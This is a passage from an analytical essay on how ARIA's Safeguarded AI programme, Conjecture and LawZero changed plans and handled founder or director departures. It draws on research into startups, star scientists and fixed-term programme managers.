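Some of the mathematicians also lost their part in the plan. Many teams had been designing ways to describe complex systems, and one researcher was supposed to combine the results. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), the mathematician John Baez reported that Dalrymple had separated all but a few teams from the main project and let the separated teams work on whatever they liked. Baez was following the project from outside and warned that his account might contain errors.

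In early 2026 ARIA cancelled the next funding round for uses such as power grids, but let existing projects finish and considered extending a few. It gave a more specific reason than it had for the machine-learning area. The original plan had allowed that companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and that a demonstration of safer access might then influence how they released it. ARIA concluded that events had already ruled out that possibility.

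### Conjecture's changes of plan

Nobody outside Conjecture had comparable power over its research. Leahy had promised in 2022 to keep control, and according to Omega the founders held most of the voting shares. Investors could refuse to provide more money, but they could not outvote the founders, and they could block a new plan only if their contracts gave them a veto. British private companies must file accounts, but they don't have to tell anyone what they are researching.

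The company nevertheless explained its first change of direction in unusual detail. In November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues wrote in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They judged research by whether it let people do something they couldn't do before. Their work on polytopes failed this test because it gave no clear way to understand a neural network better. The theory of language models as simulators was popular, but experienced researchers had not found it helpful. Leahy and colleagues thought they had spent too long polishing both.

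They were equally critical of Refine, a programme for independent researchers. Its five participants had learned a good deal about alignment but had not produced the radically different research plans Refine was meant to generate, and Conjecture decided not to repeat it. The company kept its secrecy policy on information hazards, which bound every employee. It had published the policy partly to encourage other organisations to adopt similar ones, but none had done so publicly, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately.

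Leahy and colleagues still believed the field needed many approaches, but they couldn't afford to pursue several themselves. They decided to concentrate on one agenda, work in shorter cycles and publish sooner. A reader, Alex Flint, asked how they would decide what to work on in each two-week sprint. Nobody from Conjecture replied there.

The agenda they described in November would have combined the study of networks' inner workings with research on language models, the theory of knowledge and tools for researchers. Three months later, Conjecture announced cognitive emulation as its "new primary safety proposal and research direction". Disappointing results can't fully explain the change, because the team studying networks had reportedly learned more in the two months before the retrospective than in the previous six. Leahy had his first rough ideas for cognitive emulation by then, so he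 was probably considering it when he signed the retrospective.

Black, Alfour and Chris Scammell signed the retrospective with him, but the announcement of cognitive emulation appeared under the company's name. The published record therefore shows that the leadership shared responsibility for the first change. It does not show who argued for the second or whether anyone opposed it.

Products changed the company more gradually. In 2022 Leahy and colleagues regretted not having built products earlier and set up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, which was not supposed to take resources from research. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, warned that making a product clearly profitable might take three to five years and destroy the company's focus on alignment. By late 2023 Conjecture was promoting cognitive emulation itself as a way to automate business workflows. In December 2024 it published a roadmap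 for cognitive software, signed by Leahy and Alfour. By then its research and products were almost the same thing. This avoided the conflict Pace feared but made it hard to tell whether the company had chosen a given project for safety or commercial reasons.

### How LawZero came to include agents

Bengio introduced Scientist AI as a predictor without goals, and by April 2026 he also wanted to build agents on it. He told Wiblin that his presentations had overemphasised the predictor. He said people were demanding agents, and that designing a safe one was LawZero's next research step after the guardrail. The aim widened partly because Bengio had worked on new mathematics and partly because he recognised this demand.

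He described this to Wiblin as his own recent research, not as a decision by the board that LawZero had announced only in January. A nonprofit's directors normally oversee its management and approve its budget, so LawZero's board could presumably refuse to pay for work on agents. Refusing on scientific grounds would be harder, because the directors would have to tell one of the best-known researchers in the field that he was wrong about neural networks, and risk losing the person whose reputation had helped attract LawZero's funding.

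Donors may also have some influence. Those who gave in 2025 had seen a plan for a system without goals, and the terms of their grants determine whether LawZero had to consult them about agents. Canada and Germany pledged money five months after the interview, so their officials could have asked about the wider aim first.

### Good adaptation, or one person's forecast?

A quick change of plan may show that a founder responds to evidence sooner than a committee would, but it may also mean that millions of pounds depend on one person's guess about the future. ARIA's decision shows some signs of both.

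Others could check Dalrymple's evidence, since METR published its measurements. Later events also supported him. The revised thesis cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program by itself, a job that would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. But coding was only part of the cancelled team's planned work. The team would also have produced neural networks that are easy to verify, which companies have less reason to develop on their own.

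The published reasons for the decision also leave out much of what ARIA had asked applicants for. The call for proposals allowed up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for those about the organisation, including its board, its security and how it would resist pressure for profit. Better frontier models don't remove the need for a well-governed institution to use them. Dalrymple may have had a good answer to this, but in the November interview he discussed only capabilities. ARIA later added that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, which weakened the case for such an institution.

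Ammann, Rowstron and Gur agreed with Dalrymple, which shows that he could persuade well-informed colleagues. Their agreement is weaker evidence that his forecast was right, because they may simply have accepted it. He also acknowledged that models had repeatedly surprised him, so ARIA was replacing a plan based on his earlier expectations with one based on his new ones. He was right to revise his forecast, but his earlier errors are not a reason to trust the new one more.

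Written criteria would make the two explanations easier to separate. Suppose, as an invented example, that ARIA had announced in 2024 that it would reconsider the machine-learning area if ordinary models could prove 60% of a fixed set of statements about control systems by September 2025. If the models had reached 70%, almost any director would have reopened the question, and Dalrymple's personal judgement would have mattered less. At 40%, he could still have recommended stopping, but it would have been clear that he was relying on further progress.

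ARIA had asked applicants to propose a measure for each of four technical objectives, test existing tools against it, and predict how the result would change over two years through their own work and through general progress in AI. ARIA could have published such predictions for the whole programme. The revised thesis lists questions to revisit, including whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, but doesn't state which answers would change the plan.

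A fixed test can become too easy or turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a director who had to obey it would lose the freedom that ARIA hires directors to use. It would be better for a missed or exceeded target to trigger a review than to decide automatically whether the programme changes direction. Earlier changes to Safeguarded AI show that a review can be simple. After publishing the first thesis, ARIA (2024) invited comments and brought forward its first call for teams to work on applications, because people doubted that the methods would be useful in practice.

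A record of disagreement would also help. If someone had argued for keeping the machine-learning team and Dalrymple had replied in writing, outsiders could judge how well the decision held up against criticism. Such records may exist, but ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public can use the act to request only those the department holds.

After eight months, Conjecture's leaders declared their polytope research of negligible practical use. Cognitive emulation, which replaced it, was the company's main plan for far longer, but Conjecture does not appear to have published a similar assessment of it. The turn to cognitive emulation therefore looks more like a commitment to the leaders' own idea than a response to results, although a private assessment could show otherwise.

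LawZero can still set its criteria before anyone knows how the experiments will turn out. Under the safety case, finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores would count against the predictor. The board could ask Bengio to name a finding that would count against the agentic version too.

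## What research shows about losing a founder, a leading scientist or a programme manager

The founders' judgement shaped every major change the three programmes have made, but three cases are too few to show whether somebody else would have done as well in their place. Economists have studied thousands of companies that lost a founder and hundreds of research fields that lost a leading scientist. There is less research on public programmes, such as Safeguarded AI, and nonprofits, such as LawZero.

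### Why researchers study deaths

Simply comparing companies that lost their founders with companies that kept them would be misleading. Founders often resign because a company is already failing, and its later collapse then looks like a result of the resignation. Others leave because the company is doing so well that somebody wants to buy it.

Premature deaths avoid most of this problem, since a founder's heart attack rarely has much to do with the company's sales. Researchers match each company whose founder died with a similar one whose founder lived, and compare how the two changed. Suppose both had sales of $10 million before the death. Three years later, the company that lost its founder has sales of $7 million and the other has sales of $12 million. The estimated loss is $5 million, because the first company would probably also have reached $12 million if its founder had lived.

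Because these studies examine deaths, they may overstate the damage from an orderly exit, after which a founder can still answer questions and before which they can train a successor. They may also miss some of the damage from a resignation, since a founder who resigns can hire away the best engineers.

### Startups whose founder died

Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, followed 16,127 Norwegian companies that began between 1999 and 2007 with a single majority owner. In 205 of them, that owner had died by the end of 2010. After the death, survival fell by about 25% and the risk of bankruptcy doubled. The companies showed no sign of recovering after four or five years, although Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a recovery.

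The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and again reports lasting damage. Small startups tended to close. Larger ones mostly survived but grew less, and their sales were about 60% lower on average than they would otherwise have been.

Losing any chief executive overnight is disruptive, so the harm might come from the disruption and not from the loss of that particular person. To test this, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of those hired from outside. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the damage was much greater when the chief executive was a founder. It was smaller when the founder who died had put in money but didn't work at the company.

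Research on American companies supports the same conclusion. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used payroll and tax records to study about 25,000 startups that lost a member of their first-year team. Those that lost a founder were about 26% more likely to close within a year, and the gap hardly changed over the next four years. Because the records don't show who founded a corporation, Choi's team counted the three best-paid people who were there from the first day as its founders, though some were probably just senior employees.

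Early employees were also hard to replace. When an ordinary employee from the first year died, employment and revenue fell by about 6%, and the company had not caught up ten years later. The death of someone hired in the second year did only temporary damage. Choi and colleagues think early staff know routines and have unwritten knowledge that a new recruit can't easily acquire.

*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that more employees leave a company after it loses its founder, and that the effect is stronger among those who had worked with the founder for longer. Much of the evidence comes from founders who died, so the departures can't all be due to founders recruiting their old colleagues.

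Lenders seem to trust the founder as well as the business. In a study of Brazilian startups, Medeiros Junior found that losing a founder cut a startup's credit by 63%, mainly when the founder had also been a manager.

*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, by Danny Kim and Minjae Kim, examines thousands of American startups whose founders had died. These startups became about 50% less likely to change, especially in uncertain times, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*. Danny Kim attributes this to founders having the authority and vision to push a change through, though he doesn't think this is true of every founder. Tim Westergren of the music service Pandora, for example, kept its radio format for years while listeners were moving to Spotify.

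### Founders whose boards replaced them

Founders usually lose the top job because their boards want somebody else. In *When Founders are Replaced*, Wasserman (2012) reported that half the founders in his data no longer ran their companies after a little over four years. Boards started the change in 73% of these cases.

*Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, Wasserman's study of 202 internet companies, shows that success made founders more likely to be replaced as CEO. The chance rose sharply once a founder had finished developing the product or had raised another round of investment. A fast-growing company can come to need skills its founder lacks, and each round can bring more investors onto the board.

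Startups that replace a founder do worse on average, but boards are more likely to replace the founder of a company in trouble, so this comparison doesn't show whether replacement helps. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, avoided this problem by using changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop executives from leaving to join a rival. The changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire, for reasons unconnected with any particular startup. Replacements that happened because of these changes improved performance.

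This is compatible with the Norwegian results. Both good and bad founders die, whereas a board can wait to replace a founder until it has a better candidate. Most young companies may need their founders while some would do better without them, and the boards of venture-backed companies seem able to recognise at least some of those cases.

The need for a founder may also fade as a company matures. Becker and Hvide mention an older study of 53 listed American companies. Share prices fell, on average, when a senior manager died, but rose when that manager was a chief executive who had founded the company. Investors apparently thought that those founders had stayed too long. *The throne vs. the kingdom* (Wasserman, 2015) found that American startups were worth less when their founders kept control. This link may not be causal, since the most promising companies may attract investors who insist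 on control.

A successor's first decisions may matter more than the succession. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argued from a study of young technology firms that replacing the founder with an outsider destabilises a firm less than changing the founder's model of how to employ people.

### A startup with one founder left

Coordinal Research, a small alignment startup that wound down in 2026, shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of a founder's exit from those of a company's other troubles. It was building a platform where AI agents would run safety experiments that researchers described in a sentence or two. It raised $125,000 in 2025. One co-founder left that October, and a second, who had joined in November, left in late January.

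By then the remaining founder was doing the work of an organiser, a research engineer and a cloud engineer. In about a month, the platform's average score on a test of AI research tasks rose from 0.547 to 1.624, for roughly $30,000 of computing. But a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. The founder was burned out and decided to stop unless somebody paid for the work. In April Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed budget of $1 million, citing a lack of research experience.

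Coordinal still formally exists, with a working platform and unspent computing credits, but nobody is developing the platform. In its last months, the company therefore depended almost completely on one person for continuity. Whether the co-founders' exits caused the failure is much less clear. The founder thought both separations were right and wished they had happened sooner. The founder also blamed a shortage of money, an overambitious plan, and commercial coding tools that kept making parts of the platform unnecessary. A researcher who only compared Coordinal with startups that had kept their founders would attribute the effects of all these problems to the departures.

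### When a leading scientist dies

When an organisation built around a scientist loses that person, the scientist's collaborators may produce less research. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. They compared the scientists' co-authors at medical schools (5,267 pairs of scientist and co-author) with similar researchers whose eminent co-author was still alive. After the deaths, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

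Co-authors of the best-connected scientists did not suffer the most, which suggests that the decline didn't come simply from losing a famous scientist's help with grants and journals. The decline was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that these people had lost a source of ideas that nobody else could replace.

A loss of 5 to 8% is small compared with the damage to startups, probably because the co-authors were established academics who mostly had their own positions and projects. The study did not cover students or junior researchers, who often depend on a senior scientist for their salary, topic and advice. Employees of an institute built on one scientist's plan would probably be more affected by losing that scientist than the co-authors were.

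A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined how a leading scientist's death affects the rest of the field. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more.

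A star scientist's death can therefore reduce their collaborators' output while the subfield as a whole grows. Suppose a subfield produces 100 papers a year, 20 of them by the star's collaborators. After the death, the collaborators write about 16 and everyone else writes about 87, so the total rises to 103. The shares are invented, but in the real data newcomers had made up for the lost papers within five years.

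The new papers were also unusually good, if citations are a fair measure. The number of outsiders' papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%. Many newcomers came from other fields and worked on the subfield's main questions, but drew on different literature.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field, not because the star used control of grants or journals to keep them out. Even after the death, fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators were a close group or held positions that let them limit access to funding and publication.

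In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to keep their dominant position "a bit too long". In Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, Graff Zivin stressed that stars are still very good for science and that some of the newcomers will become dominant themselves.

Both studies cover life scientists in the United States, where thousands of researchers work in neighbouring subfields and could move into one that has lost its leading scientist. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Few groups study how to build an AI without goals, so a leading scientist there might take longer to replace.

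### Programme managers who are meant to leave

Some public agencies make departures routine by appointing programme managers for fixed terms. The model comes from DARPA, the American defence research agency founded as ARPA in 1958, and newer agencies such as ARPA-E, which funds energy research, have copied it. ARIA also uses fixed terms.

Fuchs (2019) describes four parts of the model such agencies use: programmes designed from the bottom up, a flexible organisation, discretion in choosing projects, and active management. A manager asks researchers what seems possible, spots themes that several of them share, and brings those researchers together. The manager's early support then helps to convince other agencies and companies. The manager's job doesn't include supporting the technology indefinitely, so others have to take it over.

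These managers therefore have some of a founder's powers for a few years. When the US National Academies reviewed ARPA-E in 2017, they listed its programme directors' authority over programmes and projects among its defining features.

In 2016 DARPA attributed its record largely to a staff turnover of 25%, and The Washington Times (2016) reported that employees wear badges printed with an expiry date. At that rate people stay about four years on average, so the person who chooses a six-year project will usually leave before it ends. Some stay longer. Joshua Elliott, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, was a manager there from 2017 to 2023.

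DARPA was judging its own methods, and its success might be due more to its budget, its freedom or its large military customer. Fuchs lists the high turnover as one of the model's challenges, along with getting a technology to market when the government won't buy it. Power grids and software companies would be that kind of market for Safeguarded AI.

Turnover also means that someone else has to retain what the last manager learned. At ARPA-E, contractors do part of this. Booz Allen's *Founding an ARPA-Modeled Agency for Energy Innovation* says that the company's team provides continuity and institutional knowledge, because programme directors serve only three to five years. The company is advertising its own services, but its account shows one way an agency can keep knowledge when its leaders change often.

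MahEbrahimi, in a paper on DARPA-style funding, notes that there is little systematic evidence on the best practices for such agencies. Beliefs about how long a programme manager should serve, or how much a programme loses when its manager leaves, therefore rest mostly on the agencies' own experience. It is also hard to tell why a programme closes when its manager leaves. It may have lost the only person who understood it, or it may have finished its work on schedule.

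### Organisations with a cause

Russell Reynolds' *Protecting the Legacy*, one of many guides for nonprofits on replacing a founder, warns that a founder's priorities and habits can become inseparable from the organisation. That is plausible, but the guide doesn't report a study, and Russell Reynolds is a recruitment firm with a commercial interest in the subject.

The most relevant study, *Survival beyond succession?* (Haveman and Khaire, 2004), covers 2,593 magazines published in the United States between 1741 and 1860, of which 2,040 failed. Many of the magazines existed to spread a religion or to end slavery, and their founders cared more about the cause than profit. Others offered farming advice or medical news.

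Haveman and Khaire found that a founding editor's exit raised a magazine's failure rate by about 70%, while a founding publisher's exit had no clear effect. Editors decided what a magazine stood for, and publishers looked after money and printing. The damage was greater in religious and reforming magazines than in practical ones. It was worst when the founder of a strongly ideological magazine had been both editor and publisher. Haveman and Khaire had expected this, because a founder who does both jobs has less need to recruit like-minded managers who could take over.

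A connection to a church, college or learned society may have helped ideological magazines survive losing their founders, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. These organisations can provide money and legitimacy, and help find a successor who believes in the cause.

These results are weaker evidence than those on deaths. The editors left for many reasons, and some must have left because the magazine was failing. Haveman and Khaire also graded ideology by type of magazine, so a mild religious monthly counted as zealous. In their table of results, the ideology scale is labelled in the opposite direction from their text. This is probably a slip, but if the label were right, the finding about ideology would be reversed.

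Founders who stay too long are harder to study, because there is no event with a specific date to examine. The problem may be more common in nonprofits than in startups. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it doesn't go through the investment rounds that preceded many founder replacements in Wasserman's data. Its board may also find it difficult to show that the founder is failing, because progress towards a mission is harder to measure than sales.

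### What the findings predict

If the research applies to a company like Conjecture, the company is most likely to close in the first year after its founder leaves, and long-serving staff will start to leave too. If it survives, it is more likely to continue with its existing plan than to find a new one. All these risks should be lower if another founder stays.

The prediction is less certain for Conjecture because, with about 20 employees, it was larger than most of the companies in these studies. The 2015 Norwegian draft found no clear effect among the largest fifth of firms, which had more than eight employees, whereas the 2022 version found that larger startups survived but lost much of their sales. Leahy also chose to leave, and Conjecture might already have been in difficulty when he did, so a later failure would be weak evidence that his departure was the cause.

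A fixed-term public programme should survive a change of manager more easily, because the agency keeps the money and the contracts. The research gives less reason to expect the original plan to survive, since a new manager is usually as free to redirect the programme as the last one was. A successor who had already worked on the programme would know more of the unwritten reasons behind the plan. The end of funding is a greater risk than a change of manager, unless a company or another agency has agreed to maintain the tools.

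If Bengio left LawZero, his senior colleagues could probably continue their own research with a modest loss, though those whose work is closest to his would lose the most. The organisation would be more vulnerable, because it exists for a cause and Bengio provides both its scientific direction and much of its appeal to donors, like a magazine founder who was both editor and publisher. Its ties to Mila and to governments might help, as ties to a church helped a religious magazine.

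Keeping Yoshua Bengio in charge of Scientist AI for many years also carries a risk, because the researchers best placed to find a flaw in it, or a better way to build it, might hesitate to challenge him.

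## What happened when Leahy and Dalrymple stepped down

In March 2026 Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, a post on his personal blog, that the Conjecture project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. By the end of April Dalrymple had handed Safeguarded AI to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge. He stayed on as Technical Advisor.

Conjecture ended when Leahy left, while Safeguarded AI kept its staff, contracts and money after Dalrymple stepped down. This may mean that Conjecture depended on its founder and Safeguarded AI didn't. But Conjecture was in a much weaker position before anyone left, and Dalrymple had already dropped much of his original plan.

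### How Leahy moved into politics

Leahy's move to ControlAI completed a shift that had taken more than two years. He and Alfour were writing about a halt to AI development in 2023, and *The Compendium* followed in 2024. Torchbearer Community launched in 2025, according to its *Coordination takes a team*, after the two men called for a citizens' organisation to campaign for laws against existential risks from AI. They thought legislators needed to hear from ordinary people as well as technical experts. In mid-2025 ControlAI began briefing members of the US Congress and their staff, work that Leahy now leads.

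Conjecture was still trying to sell its software at that time. In August 2025 the company was using its website to seek new partners for its programming platform, which Conjecture's *Tactics* called "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". It also offered to build custom systems for selected businesses, and described a team of researchers and engineers who were developing its own large language models as well as cognitive emulation. Some of this text may have been old, but a company that had already decided to close is unlikely to have been looking for partners.

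ControlAI describes Leahy as "now focused on policy solutions". In his 2026 essay, he argued that a worldwide ban has to come before any safe design, which may explain that choice. The 2024 roadmap for cognitive emulation had already relied on such restraint, so his policy work can be read as an attempt to secure a condition the plan needed rather than as a departure from it.

The company's accounts suggest a less principled explanation, a shortage of money. Endole lists £2.9 million in cash at the end of 2024. If it had kept falling at that year's rate, it would have run out in the summer of 2025. Conjecture lasted until at least March 2026, so it must have cut its spending, earned more or found new money. The calculation is rough, because some of the money spent in 2024 may have gone to repay debts. Still, with 21 employees and about seven months' cash, Conjecture would have had trouble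 continuing under any chief executive.

Both explanations could be true. A founder who expects his research to finish too late has less reason to spend a year looking for investors, and investors have less reason to back a founder who is focused on something else.

### What became of the company

In August 2026, five months after Leahy's announcement, Conjecture's website still described cognitive emulation as something "we are building". The site had no notice of closure, and the newest article it listed was the roadmap of December 2024. Visitors who hadn't seen Leahy's blog could easily have thought the company was still operating.

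Announcing the end of Conjecture's project did not dissolve the company. Its directors can apply to have it struck off the British companies register once it has stopped trading for three months, or its shareholders can vote to liquidate it, but it is unclear whether either has happened. While the company exists, it can sell Tactics and its programming language CTAC, or release them for anyone to use. Its website mentioned neither a buyer nor an open release. If the company is dissolved while it still owns the code, the copyright passes to the Crown, and anyone who wanted to continue the work would have to ask the government for it.

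Alfour was the obvious successor. He had defended Conjecture's technical views against Paul Christiano and signed the roadmap, so he presumably knew the unwritten reasons behind cognitive emulation about as well as Leahy did. But he had also joined Leahy in politics, first with Torchbearer Community and then in the article on data-centre bans that they wrote for ControlAI. There is no sign that he tried to continue cognitive emulation elsewhere. Research on startups suggests that a company is safer if another founder stays, but this did little for cognitive emulation once both founders who had signed its roadmap were spending their time on politics.

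The other employees are harder to trace. Several of Conjecture's early researchers had left in 2023, when the company adopted cognitive emulation, so most of the people who lost their jobs in 2026 had built the later tools. They would know which tasks the method handled well and where it failed. Conjecture never published this, so much of it will be lost unless some of them write it down or use it in another job.

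In 2023 Conjecture called cognitive emulation the only AI architecture it knew of that both limits a system's abilities and makes it reason in ways people can understand. If that was correct, the closure ended the only serious attempt to build such a system. The published principles remain, and engineers can still divide a task into small readable steps without Conjecture's help. But nobody now seems to be working on the more ambitious part, a system whose developers can correctly state its limits before they run it.

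### A post designed to be temporary

Dalrymple's job was temporary, and he left at about the end of the standard three-year term without using the possible extension. ARIA treated the handover as routine and didn't explain why he left at that point. In January 2026 he had warned that strong guarantees might arrive too late to rely on, but he stayed on as the programme's adviser, which he would be unlikely to do if he had given up on it.

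In *Term-limited by design*, ARIA says it limits directors' terms because a deadline makes them decide quickly and a regular supply of new people keeps the agency from settling into habits. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive, says she saw deadlines have this effect when she worked at DARPA. Directors are supposed to leave their usual work for a few years and then return to it. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs an ARIA programme on computing hardware, came from a company he had started based on his own government-funded research. He took the job partly because he was tired of weighing long-term impact against near-term profit, which Conjecture's founders also had to do.

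ARIA says that its programmes are "designed to outlive their founders". It argues that most organisations expect a leader to carry an idea from beginning to end because they assume that continuity produces progress, an assumption ARIA does not share. ARIA made this claim in an article inviting applications for its next group of directorships, so it had an interest in making short terms sound attractive. Designing a programme to survive its first director is also easier than ensuring that its work lasts after the programme ends, and ARIA has yet to settle who will maintain Safeguarded AI's software.

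### Why Ammann could take over quickly

Ammann had helped shape Safeguarded AI from the start, most recently as its Science + Technology Lead. She had helped coordinate the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI and had answered its critics under her own name. She also took part in the conversation that led ARIA to cancel the machine-learning grant, so she had heard the reasons for the programme's largest change first-hand. Dalrymple was also still available to answer questions.

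Hiring an outsider would have taken much longer. ARIA planned to open applications in August 2026 for its next group of directors, who would start in May 2027. If it had filled the post that way, the programme would have gone about a year without a permanent director. The teams it funds would still have had their contracts, but nobody in the job would have had the authority to redirect them while the programme was changing its aims.

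Ammann's experience also makes the handover an easy test. It shows that Safeguarded AI can pass to someone who had worked beside Dalrymple since the beginning, but not that a stranger could run it from the published documents. ARIA uses fixed terms to bring in fresh thinking, and it expects Ammann to bring her own network and ideas. She may, but it isn't clear that an insider provides that fresh thinking, because she had already helped to form the ideas she inherited.

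### What survived at Safeguarded AI

Most of the large cuts to the original plan came while Dalrymple was still in charge, as a comparison of the plan of 2024 with the programme in May 2026 makes clear:

| Part of the 2024 plan | Position by May 2026 | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of £59 million | Same total | No change |
| Mathematicians designing the modelling tools | Most teams work separately from the main project | 2025 |
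| £18 million grant for a machine-learning nonprofit | ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to the mathematical tools | November 2025 |
| Common modelling language and proof checking | Still central, and now also meant for software and computer hardware | From November 2025 |
| Demonstrations in fields such as power grids | Existing projects continue, but ARIA cancelled the next funding round | Early 2026 |
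| Early agreement between rival developers to use gatekeepers | Ammann's thesis gives up this hope | Spring 2026 |

Safeguarded AI kept all its funding, and most of the teams that already had contracts kept them. The programme also kept its tools, though it uses them partly for different purposes. Dalrymple had wanted to put a gatekeeper around AI systems far more capable than any person, and to persuade rival developers to accept it. Under Ammann, who took over, the programme applies mathematical proof mainly to cybersecurity, which is useful but much less ambitious. The only part of the original idea that remains is the assumption that an untrusted AI can search for a proof as long as a simple program checks it. The eight projects on AI-written proofs that ARIA is funding with £22 million, equal to more than a third of the programme's whole budget, rely directly on this assumption.

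One might still call this the same programme, because the new work needs the same tools and much of the same expertise, though a donor who cared only about restraining superintelligence would probably call it a different one. Either way, Dalrymple's departure can't explain the changes, because he made them himself, or at least agreed to them, several months before he left.

Only two changes clearly date from Ammann's period. Dalrymple had proposed a verified firewall as the first demonstration, but by May ARIA was aiming at cybersecurity in general. The hope of an early international agreement disappeared at about the same time. Neither change looks like a break with Dalrymple. He had called the firewall a hypothesis. The agreement had already lost much of its support when ARIA cancelled the institution that was meant to show developers a safer way to work.

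ARIA's leadership also changed. Fisher succeeded Ilan Gur as chief executive in February 2026, about two months before the handover, and ARIA's chair left in September. Of the four people who had discussed stopping the machine-learning grant the previous autumn, two had left their posts by May. Fisher had once led the American research programme that inspired the firewall, so she may have encouraged the turn towards software. She can't have started it, because Dalrymple described the plan before she arrived, although he already knew she was coming. Because the director and chief executive changed so close together, it is hard to say whose preferences will explain what the programme does next.

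### Did the departures cause anything?

How much of the blame for a closure belongs to a founder's exit depends on the state of the company beforehand, as an example with invented numbers shows. Take 100 companies that are short of money and customers. Suppose 70 of them would close within a year if their founders stayed, and 90 would close if the founders left. If the founders do leave, then of the 90 closures only 20, or 22%, happened because of it. Now take 100 healthy companies, of which 10 would close with their founders and 30 without them. Here the departures explain 20 of the 30 closures, or 67%. Losing a founder does equal damage in both groups, with 20 extra closures in every 100 companies, but a closure in the healthy group is much better evidence of that damage. (The calculation assumes that no founder saves a company by leaving.)

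Conjecture was probably one of the troubled companies, so its closure is weak evidence that it could not have survived without Leahy. The evidence is weaker still because he announced his exit and the end of the project together, so no successor tried to run Conjecture without him. We can't know whether a new chief executive would have found customers for Tactics.

Leahy's campaigning may have harmed Conjecture more than his resignation did, because it left him less time to raise money and supervise engineers. If the company depended on him for that work, the damage would have built up gradually from 2023 on, and comparing the company before and after he resigned would reveal little of it. Showing this would require records of how he spent his time and of what investors and customers said when they turned the company down, and neither is public.

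Rapid progress at the leading AI companies put pressure on both programmes. ARIA gives it as the reason for the turn to cybersecurity. The effect on Conjecture is less certain, but its sales argument was that ordinary language models were too unreliable for routine business, and this became less convincing as models improved. A business that could get tolerable results from a general-purpose model had less reason to pay for a chain of carefully bounded steps. The safety argument for bounded systems was, if anything, stronger than before, but customers were not buying them for safety.

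When Dalrymple gave up on the machine-learning team, ARIA could move the team's £18 million to other work without asking anyone to invest again. To change course in the same way, Conjecture would have had to persuade new investors or customers while its cash ran down. A company with seven months' money might not have survived a change of plan like Dalrymple's in 2025. With a £59 million public budget, Leahy could have gone on developing cognitive emulation for years, or handed it to Alfour.

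Public money did not protect the idea behind Safeguarded AI to the same degree, because it left the programme's leaders free to change the plan, and they dropped several of its main parts. Leahy and Alfour kept to cognitive emulation for three years, and it ended with their project.

So far Ammann has worked mostly with a plan that she and Dalrymple revised together. She has hardly used her authority to depart from it, because the programme has not yet announced a result that contradicts the new direction. One such result would be that AI systems write proofs easily but attackers still get in through whatever the specifications leave out. Ammann would then have to decide whether to rewrite the specifications, try another field or stop, and Dalrymple could only advise her.

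## What LawZero has done to outlast Bengio

LawZero has not had to manage without Bengio, who is still its scientific director, but it has given other people some of the work he would otherwise do. Bengio was its only president when it launched on 3 June 2025. Sixteen days later it appointed a second, Sam Ramadori, as Hemmadi reported in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab* (2025).

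### A second president

Bengio leads the science and Ramadori, as executive director, runs the organisation. LawZero hired him to expand its technical team, raise more donations and build a working system of governance. He previously headed BrainBox AI, a Montréal company whose software reduces the energy that buildings use for heating and cooling. According to BetaKit's *BrainBox AI CEO Sam Ramadori joins Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero*, BrainBox AI had 190 employees, over six times as many as LawZero had in early 2026.

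Having a second president mainly helps LawZero keep running if Bengio leaves, since Ramadori could still sign contracts, pay salaries and hire people. Staff other than Bengio already handle some dealings with funders. When NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, Ramadori thanked the company in LawZero's announcement (2026). Catherine Saine, a vice-president, commented for Hemmadi's report on the talks with Ottawa.

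But Ramadori made his career in companies and investment firms, so he could hardly settle a dispute about how to train a predictor. LawZero has not said publicly what happens if the two presidents disagree. Its home page still describes it as "led by Professor Yoshua Bengio".

### The research directors

Two senior directors share the technical management below Bengio. Philippe Beaudoin leads research. According to LawZero, he worked at Google on recommendations for the Chrome browser, and in 2016 he and Bengio were among the co-founders of Element AI, a Montréal company. Iulian Serban leads research and development. His previous company, Korbit, taught software engineering and data science to more than 20,000 students and built a tool that found bugs in its customers' code. LawZero says Bengio was one of his two doctoral supervisors.

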